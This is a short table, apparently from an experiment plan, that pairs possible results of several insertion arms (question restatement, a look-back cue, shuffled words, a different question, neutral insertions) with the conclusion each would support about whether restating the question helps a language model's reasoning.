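| Restatement beats every other arm | Stating the question helps, beyond length, cue and vocabulary |
| Cue matches restatement, and both beat neutral | Telling the model to look back is enough |
| All five insertions match, and all beat none | The interruption or the extra tokens help, whatever the words |
| Shuffled matches restatement, and both beat cue | The question's words and numbers are enough |
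| Other question matches restatement, and both beat cue | The form of a restatement helps, whatever its content |
| Restatement beats only the other-question and shuffled arms | Those two controls did harm, and restatement has no demonstrated benefit |
| Restatement repairs failures but spoils as many successes | The insertion is useful only if something else can identify failing traces |
| All six arms match, and the positive control works | Restating the question at this point has no effect large enough to matter in this model |
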